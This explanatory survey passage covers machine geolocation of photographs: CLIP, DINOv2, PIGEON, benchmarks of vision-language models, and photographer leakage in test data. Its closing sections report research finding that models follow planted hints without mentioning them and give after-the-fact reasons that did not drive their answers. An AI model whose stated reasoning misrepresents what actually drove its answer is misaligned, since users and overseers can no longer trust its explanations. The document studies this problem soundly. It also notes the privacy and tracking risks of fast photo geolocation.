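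Two of the largest research teams have turned away from seeking complete explanations, at least for now. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey explains that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Another reason for the change is that newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to catch problems by reading a model's output and increase the need to inspect its internal activity directly.

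## General models that locate photographs, 2021–2026

The scene and place networks of the 2010s each learned one task from pictures that people had labelled or sorted for it. Since 2021, researchers have usually started from models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures for no particular task. Some of these general models can recognise a kitchen or name the country where a photograph was taken, although nobody trained them specifically to do either.

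### Pictures and their captions

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published one of the first general models, CLIP, in 2021. They collected 400 million pictures from the internet with the text that appeared beside them. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and the text belong together.

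Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, which in CLIP's case was 32,768. The program scales every list to length 1 and calculates a score for each combination of picture i and text j:

s(i, j) = (uᵢ · vⱼ) ÷ τ

Here uᵢ describes the picture, vⱼ describes the text, and uᵢ · vⱼ is their similarity. The fitting procedure also adjusts τ, which controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. The loss then works like two multiple-choice tests, one that matches each picture to its text and one that matches each text to its picture:

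loss = −(1 ÷ 2N) × sum over i of { log [e^s(i, i) ÷ sum over j of e^s(i, j)] + log [e^s(i, i) ÷ sum over j of e^s(j, i)] }

A batch might hold two pairs, a kitchen and a beach, with τ set to 0.1. If the kitchen picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the beach caption, dividing by τ gives scores of 3 and 2. The right caption then gets a probability of 0.73, and the picture adds 0.31 to the sum. If training moves the similarities to 0.5 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.98 and the picture adds only 0.02.

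Each half of this formula is the loss of an ordinary scene classifier, with captions in place of categories, so the categories no longer have to be fixed before training. To recognise scenes with CLIP, a person writes "a photo of a kitchen", "a photo of an office" and so on, and the program chooses the text most similar to the picture. The largest version was right about 68% of the time on the 397 categories of the SUN database, without training on any of SUN's labelled pictures. The most reliable human participants in 2010 were about as accurate.

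Captions also contain place names. If enough holiday pictures of tiled house fronts come with the word "Lisbon", the two networks will give tiles and "Lisbon" similar lists. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the 237 Im2GPS photographs by finding the most similar picture in a collection with known coordinates and copying its location. This put about 62% of the photographs within 750 kilometres, compared with 54% for PlaNet. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, CLIP used one million located pictures as examples and PlaNet used 91 million. This comparison slightly favours CLIP because it had already learned from 400 million other pictures, although nobody had chosen those for their locations.

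### Learning from pictures alone

Captions leave out most of what a picture shows. They rarely mention details such as the spacing of the windows, which a robot needs to tell one street from another. DINOv2, which Maxime Oquab and colleagues at Meta released in 2023, learned from 142 million pictures without text or labels.

The method, called self-supervised learning, uses two copies of a network, known as the student and the teacher. They receive different crops of the same picture, perhaps a chimney and the whole house. Each outputs probabilities for thousands of categories that nobody has defined, and the loss measures their disagreement:

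loss = −sum over categories k of pₖ(teacher) × log pₖ(student)

Suppose there are only two categories and the teacher's output is 0.9 and 0.1. A student output of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a matching output of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the minimum, 0.33. The procedure adjusts only the student by this loss. The teacher follows slowly, as a running average of the student's weights:

new teacher weight = m × old teacher weight + (1 − m) × student weight

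where m is just below 1. The two copies could agree perfectly by always giving the same output, so the procedure also forces the outputs for a batch to spread across the categories. In addition, it hides patches of the picture from the student and compares the student's output for each hidden patch with the teacher's. This second task produces a useful description of every patch as well as of the whole picture. Meta's successor, DINOv3, followed in 2025 and learned from about 1.7 billion pictures.

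### Streets, seasons and forests

Place recognition changed quickly after DINOv2. A system called AnyLoc used its features with no further training on places and competed with specialised networks. Most newer systems adjust the last layers of DINOv2 and learn their own way of summarising the patches. Zhu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *DC-VLAQ*, added CLIP's features as a correction:

combined = DINOv2 features + F(CLIP features − DINOv2 features)

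where F is a learned set of weights. On a Pittsburgh street test, DINOv2 alone reached a recall at 1 of 93.7%, simple addition of the two kinds of feature 93.5%, and the learned correction 94.3%. The correction therefore helps slightly, and most of the ability comes from DINOv2. Set beside NetVLAD, the leading network of 2016, the recall figures are as follows:

| Test | Main difficulty | NetVLAD | DC-VLAQ |
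|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | Changes in viewpoint | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Tokyo 24/7 | Day and night | 60.6% | 98.7% |
| MSLS challenge | Towns and countryside over time | 35.1% | 81.7% |
| Nordland | Seasons along a Norwegian railway | 6.4% | 92.8% |
| AmsterTime | Archive and recent pictures of Amsterdam | 16.3% | 66.8% |

The two systems learned from different street pictures, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the general features. But accuracy on Nordland, which shows the same track in snow and in summer, has risen from very low to nearly perfect. Investigators use the same kind of matching indoors. TraffickCam, for example, helps them find where a trafficking victim was photographed. It compares the photograph's background with pictures of hotel rooms that travellers have uploaded.

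Training pictures of the same place under different conditions are still scarce. For *AdaptVPR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 160,000 artificial ones by changing the weather or time of day in street pictures, or adding vehicles and pedestrians. A program rejected pictures in which the buildings or the road had shifted, because these would have taught the network that two different places were the same. The added pictures raised recall at 1 by up to 9.2%.

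Forests have no buildings for a model to use as landmarks. In *Beyond Appearance*, Matheson, McShanag and colleagues (2026) tested MegaLoc, a strong recent system, on trails through two eucalypt forests in Queensland. They took about 300 pictures from each walk and counted a match as correct if the two pictures were taken within 25 metres of each other.

| Second walk | Venman forest | Karawatha forest |
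|---|---|---|
| Same direction, 14 months later | 87.5% | 72.9% |
| Opposite direction | 38.0% | 15.4% |

In *Geometry-Conditioned Visual Place Recognition in Natural Environments*, Nedov, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report that walking in the opposite direction harmed recognition far more than 14 months of plant growth, even though the opposite walk took place on the same day as the first. Part of this comes from scoring matches by distance alone, since many of these queries would have no correct answer if a match required visual overlap. The failures in the same direction are more informative. MegaLoc missed 34 of 271 such queries in Venman, mostly because another stretch of trail with similar trees looked more like the query than the correct one did.

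Matheson and colleagues then tried adding other kinds of information, of which the order of the pictures helped most. If a match is right, the pictures just before the query should match those just before the stored picture, so the program averaged the similarity over five pictures in a row. Recall in Venman after 14 months rose to 94.1%. The share of queries the robot could accept without any false matches, which matters more for building a map, rose from 50.9% to 71.6%.

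Written descriptions were of little use, even though a capable general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote them. When the program compared long descriptions instead of the pictures themselves, recall was at most 22.1%, compared with 4.0% by chance. By three standard measures, descriptions of the same place were at most 1.09 times as similar as descriptions of different places. A phrase like "a dirt track between tall eucalypts" fits nearly the whole trail, much as Polanyi's description of an acquaintance fits millions of strangers. Mapping the positions of the tree trunks did even worse, with a recall of at most 15.1%.

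Distance estimates look more promising. Nedov and colleagues used a second general model to estimate how far away each part of a forest picture was, and fed the estimates to a DINOv2 network they had trained on the same forests. Average recall between walks rose from 61.4% to 66.4%, and the gains were largest on the opposite and the later walks.

### PIGEON plays GeoGuessr

General features also changed geolocation. In 2023 Lukas Haas, Michal Skreta, Silas Alberti and Chelsea Finn at Stanford built PIGEON on CLIP's image encoder. They trained it on Street View images from 100,000 GeoGuessr locations, using four images per location that together covered a 360-degree view.

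The Stanford group first continued CLIP's training with captions generated from databases. A caption might name the region, the climate or the side of the road on which people drive. A rule writer could have started from the same facts, but using them as training text meant that nobody had to describe what a temperate climate or left-hand traffic looks like in a photograph.

PIGEON then divides the world into about 2,200 cells. Where possible these follow administrative borders, since signs and road markings often change there. PlaNet's loss had treated every wrong cell alike, so the cell next door cost as much as one on another continent. PIGEON's loss gives partial credit, with a target for each cell i of

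yᵢ = e^(−(dᵢ − d) ÷ τ)

where dᵢ is the distance from the photograph's true location to the centre of cell i, and d is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. If τ is 75 kilometres and the correct centre is 50 kilometres away, the correct cell has a target of 1. A neighbour whose centre is 125 kilometres away has a target of 0.37, and a cell 800 kilometres away has one of about 0.00005. The loss is −sum of yᵢ × log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the network's probability for the cell. Finally, PIGEON refines its guess by comparing the picture with groups of training locations inside the most likely cells.

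PIGEON named the right country for 92% of its test locations and placed 40% within 25 kilometres, with a median error of 44 kilometres. In games against people who didn't know they were playing a program, it ranked in the top 0.01% of players. It also won all six of its matches against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professionals. If the two were equally good, PIGEON would win all six matches only once in 64 series, so this is stronger evidence of greater skill than PlaNet's 28 wins in 50 rounds against well-travelled amateurs.

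### Naming a place without special training

PIGEON was built specifically to locate photographs. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, can do the same task when someone asks where a photograph was taken. A picture network, often trained like CLIP, turns patches of the photograph into lists of numbers in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then produces its answer piece by piece, as it would for a written question. Its training text may include travel guides, street directories and advice for GeoGuessr players, so it can connect a pub sign in the picture with an address that appeared only in that text.

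Alan Ritter, quoted by Georgia Tech (2026), recalls that when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could handle pictures, the company said it was not good at geolocation beyond recognising a city or a famous monument. But Ritter and colleagues, who later built the GeoRC benchmark of experts' reasons, found that such models were among the best systems available for geolocation.

Bellingcat, an investigative group that often has to locate photographs, began testing general models in June 2025. It ran 500 tests using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, while Google Lens, a conventional search for similar pictures, beat most of the models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports the second round, two months later, which left out five photographs that Bellingcat had since published. Google's AI Mode came first, and OpenAI's new GPT-5 did clearly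 worse than o4-mini-high. One photograph showed a hotel on the Dutch coast with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models had placed it in the right country, but often in Scheveningen, a resort with a better-known Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France, and only AI Mode identified the right town, Noordwijk.

*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that they performed better in North America and Western Europe than elsewhere, and better on cities and landmarks than on other scenes.

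### How close to superhuman?

On 10 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic stated in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* that the best language models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Anthropic had tested several models on 6,000 Flickr photographs spread across the continents. The models were given only the picture, without a search engine, map or location data.

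| Model or player | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr players, top 0.01% | 151 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr players, Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

One photograph showed a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town, while two weaker models mistook it for a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand.

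The human figures in the table come from the PIGEON group's data on GeoGuessr duels, which use Street View scenes rather than the photographs given to the models. Players could turn and move around, which gave them more to go on than a single picture, but they had to answer against the clock and may have faced emptier roads than people usually photograph for Flickr. Nobody can say whether these differences helped or hurt the players overall without testing people on the same 6,000 photographs. The possibility that the models memorised the photographs is a smaller concern, since Anthropic got similar results with photographs from after the models' training.

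Bellingcat responded with a harder test. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photographs that had never appeared online and asked for one pair of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed over half the photographs within 25 kilometres, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures, and several placed at least ten within one kilometre. None came close to finding the exact spot reliably. Postma and Ramalho consider the exact spot the goal of geolocation, because an investigator's answer is wrong if it names the wrong street.

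They also changed the score. GeoGuessr awards points by a formula that the Stanford group worked out:

points = 5,000 × e^(−d ÷ 1,492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 2,000 kilometres away earns 1,309 points and one 200 kilometres away earns 4,373. But an error of 5 kilometres earns 4,983 and an error of 500 metres earns 4,998, so the formula hardly rewards the last part of the search. Bellingcat added a logarithmic score, in which each tenfold improvement counts the same.

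The choice of score can change which tool ranks first. In 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Shanghai news outlet, known in English as The Paper, gave ten phone pictures from ten countries to six tools, some of which could search the web. ChatGPT had the smallest median error, 0.39 kilometres, but the commercial service GeoSeer earned the most GeoGuessr points. Under GeoGuessr scoring, placing a photograph within 1 kilometre instead of 25 gains only about 80 points, whereas a guess on the wrong continent can lose nearly 5,000. With ten photographs and one attempt at each, the ranking means little. The fact-checkers had judged a Los Angeles street with a labelled bus stop the easiest picture, but it ranked only seventh of the ten by the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan.

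Whether the best models are superhuman therefore depends on whom they are compared with. They are more accurate than the best players are in their game, but none of these tests included an investigator with a day to spend, satellite images and a search engine. The comparison matters less for privacy, because few people who post a photograph expect a stranger to spend a day locating it, and a model takes only moments. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists identification and tracking among the risks.

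### Where was it taken, or who took it?

All these scores measure how often a system is right, but they don't show which cues it used, and sometimes the useful cue has nothing to do with the place. Earlier networks had relied on the shape of the pictures in a scene collection and on the cars parked along Pittsburgh's streets. In November 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reported a shortcut that affected most of the standard geolocation tests.

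Suppose a volunteer drives around Botswana with a dashboard camera and uploads thousands of pictures, all with the same tilt, the same tint and perhaps the same scratch on the windscreen. If some of them are in the training data and others are in the test, a program can place a test picture in Botswana by matching these features, without having learned anything about the country. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this photographer leakage, counting each uploading account as one photographer.

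They first checked how common the overlap was, by comparing the accounts behind the test pictures with those behind the pictures that systems train on or search:

| Test | Test pictures whose photographer is also in the reference data |
|---|---|
| OpenStreetView-5M | 98.2% |
| YFCC4k | 75.3% |
| YFCC26k | 70.2% |
| MP16-Reason-Test | 56.0% |
| Im2GPS3k | 0% |

OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of about five million street pictures, keeps its test pictures at least one kilometre from any training picture and never splits a continuous series of pictures between the two sets. But pictures that one person took on different days can still end up in both. Even among test pictures at least 100 kilometres from all training pictures, 87% were taken by someone whose pictures are also in the training set. Im2GPS3k avoids this problem, but only 198 people took its 2,997 pictures, so its scores depend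 heavily on a few of them.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues divided OpenStreetView-5M again so that no photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set. This left 82% of the training pictures. Since a smaller training set might itself lower the scores, they also made a control set of the same size by removing pictures at random. They trained the same systems on each set and tested them on the same 126,972 pictures.

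PLONK, a leading system that learns how likely each location is for a given picture, named the right country for 72.7% of test pictures after training on the full set and 73.2% after training on the control, which had a sixth fewer pictures. Its accuracy fell to 46.6% when the training and test pictures came from different photographers. Accuracy also fell from 69.6% with the control to 42.4% for a method that copies the location of the most similar training picture, and from 59.3% to 20.3% for a classifier with cells like PlaNet's. For all three methods, scores with the full set and the control differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

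Separating photographers could also have left some regions without training pictures, which would make the test harder for a legitimate reason. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only test pictures from cells that still contained training pictures. PLONK still lost 24.8 points, nearly as many as before. On official test pictures whose photographers had stayed in the training set, training on the new set gave results no worse than the control.

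The ranking of systems changed as well. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, which made it affordable to include commercial models, country accuracy was as follows:

| System | Usual data | Same-size control | Photographers separated | Change in rank among 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.6% | 73.7% | 46.9% | 1st to 4th |
| GeoRanker | 70.8% | 70.1% | 47.8% | 2nd to 3rd |
| Most similar picture | 70.7% | 70.4% | 42.4% | 3rd to 6th |
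| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | – | 66.4% | 4th to 1st |
| Cell classifier | 60.4% | 58.8% | 20.2% | 5th to 11th |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | – | 57.9% | 6th to 2nd |

The Flickr test YFCC4k shows the same reversal without any new division of the data. At the one-kilometre threshold, GeoRanker beat Gemini by 6.4 points on pictures by photographers in GeoRanker's database, but lost by 9.5 points on pictures by other photographers.

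The similarity search shows how the shortcut works. For 58% of the queries whose photographer was in the database, the closest match was a picture by the same person. Picking at random among stored pictures at the same distance from the query would have given 32%. When the closest match lay 200 to 1,000 kilometres from the query, it was by the same photographer 45% of the time, against an expected 10%. Pictures by one person tend to show similar scenery, but that can't explain the matches at that distance.

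Jiang and colleagues also used DINOv2 as an independent measure of similarity. They paired candidates that were equally similar to the query and equally far from it, one by the same photographer and one by somebody else. The search still tended to rank the same photographer's picture higher. A second system, G3, did the same. It was trained only on Flickr pictures, none of them by these street photographers, so it can't have memorised their styles. More likely, its features record traces of the camera and how someone holds it, along with everything else in the picture.

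The results for the two general models warrant more caution. Their accuracy stayed the same because Jiang and colleagues did not retrain them, and only the companies know which pictures the models learned from. Those pictures may well have included others by the test photographers. The researchers checked for memorised answers on YFCC4k and found little sign of them: about 0.5% of the two models' guesses fell within 10 metres of the true location.

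They also found that 274 of the 5,000 street pictures had coordinates printed on them, which a model that reads text can copy. This is another shortcut, and it favours the general models, but it's too small to explain their lead. Even if Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol had got all 274 countries right by reading the coordinates, they would still have been right on 64% and 55% of the remaining pictures. No specialised system could have exceeded 51% on those pictures once the photographers were separated.

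PLONK's 73% correctly measured its success rate with photographers in its training data, but was a poor guide to its performance on other people's photographs, which is what matters for privacy or a police inquiry. An attribution map would probably not have revealed this problem. A photographer's tint and tilt affect the whole picture, so the map could still highlight plausible clues such as a road sign or a house front.

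Dividing the data differently exposed the shortcut, but only because Flickr and Mapillary, the source of the street pictures, record who uploaded each picture. The same approach works for any cue that someone has thought of and can sort the pictures by, such as the make of camera or the year, but not for cues that nobody suspects.

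## Whether a model's stated reasons for a location are its real ones, 2023–2026

In May 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tested how well OpenAI's o3, a vision-language model that reasons in writing before it answers, could tell where photographs were taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown it a picture of a beach, and o3 correctly identified Marina State Beach in California. Its explanation listed tan sand, medium surf, an American style of kite and a grey winter sky, which would fit many beaches.

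In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Alexander used Piper's long prompt with harder pictures. The first came from Street View and the rest were his own unpublished photographs. He took screenshots to remove any hidden location data and mirrored the pictures to make them harder to match.

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but a point about 180 km away |
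| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Trail above Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student's bedroom | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of brown water | Mekong River, Thailand | River Ganges, India |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

o3's explanations bothered Alexander more than its misses did. It correctly placed the plain in the Llano Estacado after remarking on the grass, the sky and the lack of distinctive soil. He doubted that these details could rule out every other featureless plain on Earth. He still concluded that o3 seemed to use cues a person could understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky or water.

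That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because much of the evidence for it is o3's own account. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects further tests by Alexander's readers. One reader's results suggested that o3 did best at tourist spots, which Alexander thought was the most useful rule of thumb. Another reader argued that anyone who plants a flag among bare rocks and photographs it is quite likely to be near Everest. If o3 relied on a guess like that, its remarks about the rocks don't explain how it chose the location.

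### Three questions about one reason

Suppose a model places a photograph in Portugal and gives the tiles on a house front as its reason. One can ask three things about that reason:

- Would an expert on Portuguese streets have mentioned the tiles?
- Is the reason grounded, meaning that the picture does show tiles?
- Is it faithful, meaning that the tiles influenced the answer?

The answers need not agree. A model might recognise the street from its training pictures and then mention the tiles because people associate them with Portugal. An expert would approve and the tiles are there, but the reason is not faithful. Or the model might mistake a patterned poster for tiles and choose Portugal because of it. That reason is faithful but not grounded. The same was true when a rule system mistook a chest of drawers for a stove and reported a stove.

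The reason also includes a claim about geography, that such tiles point to Portugal. That claim can be wrong even when the tiles are in the photo and did affect the answer.

### What champion players would have said

Radu Casapu, who won the GeoGuessr World Championship in 2025, explained to Georgia Tech how he located a photograph of a country road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or neighbouring Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

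Casapu and two other top players wrote 800 such explanations for 500 Street View scenes. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) used them to grade vision-language models' explanations. The players had to describe what they saw so that a non-expert could find it. "Short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap" was acceptable, but "an Austrian bollard" was not.

A language model did the grading. It took each of the model's statements and scored from 0 to 100 how well any statement by the expert supported it. The average is the precision. It then took each of the expert's statements and looked for support among the model's, which gives the recall. The final score combines the two:

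F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model gives three reasons that score 100, 50 and 0, its precision is the average, 50. If the expert gave five reasons, and they score 100, 50, 0, 0 and 0, the recall is 30 and the F1 score is 37.5. A model's reason gets no credit for naming the same country as the expert's reason unless both cite the same kind of evidence. The grader's scores correlated at 0.69 with those of the human players, which is high enough for comparing averages over hundreds of scenes but too low for judging a single explanation.

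| Source of the explanations | F1 score | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Text model told the location but shown no picture | 18.1 | – |
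| Expert explanations of a different scene | 1.9 | – |

The experts' own score is only 57 because each mentioned a few telling details and left out the rest. A true reason that the expert omitted therefore counts against a model as much as an invented one.

The text model scored 18 without seeing the picture. It knew the city and country, so it could list what such places usually contain, and some of that matched what the experts had seen. Anyone who already knows the answer can produce a partly convincing explanation in this way. The smaller open models did see the picture, but scored only a little higher. Among the commercial models, more accurate guesses did not come with better explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country far more often than GPT-4.1, but their explanations scored the same.

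Talreja and colleagues sorted the errors into four classes:

- Misattribution: Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a white roadside post with an orange reflector as proof of Germany, but the road was in Czechia.
- Hallucination: the same model identified a distant factory as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. The photograph came from India.
- False tool use: Qwen3-VL described examining Google Earth, although it had no access to any tools. Piper's prompt for o3 had warned against the same habit.
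- Irrelevance: Llama 3.2 noted that a blue sky with white clouds was consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia.

The models also missed small details that the experts used, such as the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama. Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose such detail when they shrink the picture. To test this, they gave Gemma 3 the same scene at full size and at 256 by 256 pixels. It guessed North Dakota from the full-size picture and Kharkiv, Ukraine, from the smaller one. It cited overhead power lines both times, first as a common sight in rural North America and then as a significant clue to a farming area. If the same lines can support either guess, they probably had little effect on which one the model chose.

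James Hays, who worked on both Im2GPS and GeoRC, thinks this is typical. He told Georgia Tech that models implicitly recognise a place "for many reasons" and then look for evidence to support the answer. He finds it suspicious that the details they invent so often fit the correct country. If models really based their answers on invented details, we would expect them to be wrong more often. The argument is good, but it rests on reading the explanations, and no experiment in GeoRC tests it.

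GeoRC measures agreement with experts, which covers the first of the three questions and part of the second. The newest model it includes, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, and much stronger ones have followed. One later system, GeoSkill, reached a recall of 63 on the same explanations, close to the experts' 65, according to *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026). A high recall shows only that the system mentioned most of what the experts had mentioned, though the paper lists this result under "reasoning faithfulness".

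*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "faithful" in a similar way. It takes 861 visual clues from videos in which people locate 310 pictures step by step, and checks how many of them appear in each model's reasoning. Clues that narrow down the location more count for more. Suppose a street sign alone would support an answer scoring 0.6, the trees alone 0.2, and both together 0.7. The sign adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after the trees, so its weight is the average, 0.55. The trees get 0.15 by the same method. But these scores are another model's estimates of what the clues could support, so the weights measure how useful a clue is to anybody. A model could mention the sign without having used it to reach its answer.

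### Changing the cue

Testing whether a cue influenced an answer requires changing that cue and nothing else. Alexander came close to this with the brown water. One reason o3 gave for ranking the Mekong only fourth was that upstream dams have recently turned the lower river from brown to blue-green. He reran the test, adding that the picture dated from 2008, and o3 ranked the Mekong first, as expected if the stated reason had affected its ranking. This was a single run, and o3 still placed the spot more than a thousand miles from the right one, but the result is better evidence of faithfulness than any of the explanations alone.

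Most experiments add a cue rather than remove one. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Language models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote explanations that justified that choice without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried something similar on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

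Models' stated reasons seem to be even less reliable when pictures are involved. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) planted cues in images as well as in text, and found that models, even those specialised in reasoning, rarely mentioned the subtle visual ones. Many models also reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another, which may be a useful warning sign.

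The most detailed experiment is by Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*. They asked models for the colour of a shape, then added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong answer, a written hint that did so, or both. For Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, they used 50 pictures it had answered correctly without any cue:

| Misleading cues | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
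|---|---|---|
| Marks on the picture | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and a written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The model was misled more often in the second condition, though someone who read only its explanations would think it had improved, because they now mentioned a cue in most cases. The explanations were also incomplete, since 41 of the 49 wrong answers came with no mention of the marks. When asked to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues, the model acknowledged a cue in every wrong answer on a matched set of 40 pictures, but it still got 39 of them wrong.

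Rahimiakbar and colleagues then asked whether the written reasoning does anything at all. They took 50 photographs with a recoloured object, kept the misleading cues in place, and put different text before the model's final answer:

| Text placed before the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the version without cues | 30 of 50 |
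| Only the answer it had given without cues | 38 of 50 |
| Its reasoning without cues, with the answer edited out | 1 of 50 |

The reasoning helped only when it contained the answer, and the answer alone helped more. The reasoning left after editing was mostly generic, so this doesn't prove that detailed visual reasoning would be useless. But it shows that if the answer changes when the explanation is changed, that is only weak evidence that the stated reasons led to the answer.

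Newer commercial models also follow planted cues. On the coloured shapes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed them in 12 of 34 cases and did not mention them in six of those. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 15 of 36 cases, two of them without mentioning the cue, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 20 of 42, always mentioning a cue. On the recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna never followed the cues and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in only two of 49 cases. The numbers are small, and these are the makers' lighter models.

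If place photographs work the same way, a model will tend to mention a shop sign it has read and leave out the tint of the picture, but this is a guess, since none of these experiments asked where a photograph was taken. *GeoContext* (2026) applies the method to geolocation by keeping the photograph fixed and adding a sentence such as "I took this photo near X" to the question. One version also warns that the user may be mistaken and that the model should rely on what it sees. The paper names two failures, relying heavily on such hints and falsely confirming the user's claims about a location.

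### Editing the street

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, changed the photographs themselves. Their aim was privacy, but their method doubles as a test of stated reasons. They had o3 list the cues that gave away a location, chose one, and used an image editor to remove it, replace it or add a false one. On 172 pictures of the kind people post online, o3's accuracy was as follows:

| Edit | Correct city |
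|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| Cue removed | 22.1% |
| Cue replaced | 15.4% |
| False cue added | 13.2% |

For one photograph from Columbus, Ohio, o3 gave the correct city and based its explanation on the Tiffany and Gucci shopfronts. When the researchers removed the Tiffany shopfront, it still answered Columbus but gave other details as its reasons. After they added a plaque naming José Martí, the Cuban writer, both the answer and the explanation changed to Florida.

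The Tiffany shopfront may still have mattered, because the remaining details could have been enough without it. The same can happen when researchers switch off one unit in a network. Adding a cue avoids this problem and shows directly that o3 can follow it. Xu and colleagues give this example of the explanation changing but don't count how often it happened.

Their choice of cue also limits what the removals can show. They ranked each cue by

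score = 0.8 × (1 − share of the picture it covers) + 0.2 × o3's estimate of its relevance

A street sign that covers 1% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.3 scores 0.85, while a palace that covers 40% and has a relevance of 1 scores 0.68. The formula suits people who want to keep most of their holiday photograph, but it led the researchers to often remove a small cue instead of the one o3 had rated most important.

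### Landmarks in the wrong city

Some cues dominate an answer so strongly that a measurement shows it without any explanation in words. Las Vegas has a copy of the Eiffel Tower, and a model may place a photograph of it in Paris. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, measured this pull by giving a model the whole picture, the picture with the landmark covered, and the landmark alone. The place that the model names for the landmark alone is the tempting answer, here Paris. The first measure is how much the landmark raises the probability of that answer:

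intensity = log P(Paris | whole picture) − log P(Paris | landmark covered)

The second is how far it shifts the balance from the true place to the tempting one:

harm = log [P(Las Vegas) ÷ P(Paris)] with the landmark covered − log [P(Las Vegas) ÷ P(Paris)] for the whole picture

Suppose the model gives Paris 60% and Las Vegas 20% for the whole picture, but Paris 10% and Las Vegas 40% once the tower is covered. With natural logarithms, the intensity is 1.8 and the harm is 2.5. The model was already picking up evidence for Las Vegas from the rest of the picture, but the tower outweighed it.

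The researchers collected 3,000 pictures with high values on both measures. GPT-4o placed 30.5% of them within 25 kilometres, and the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL placed 16.8%. These scores are low partly because the researchers used a larger Qwen model's mistakes to select the pictures. Further training raised the 7B model's score to 27.3%. This training rewarded both correct locations and explanations that covered many parts of the picture and that another model judged sound.

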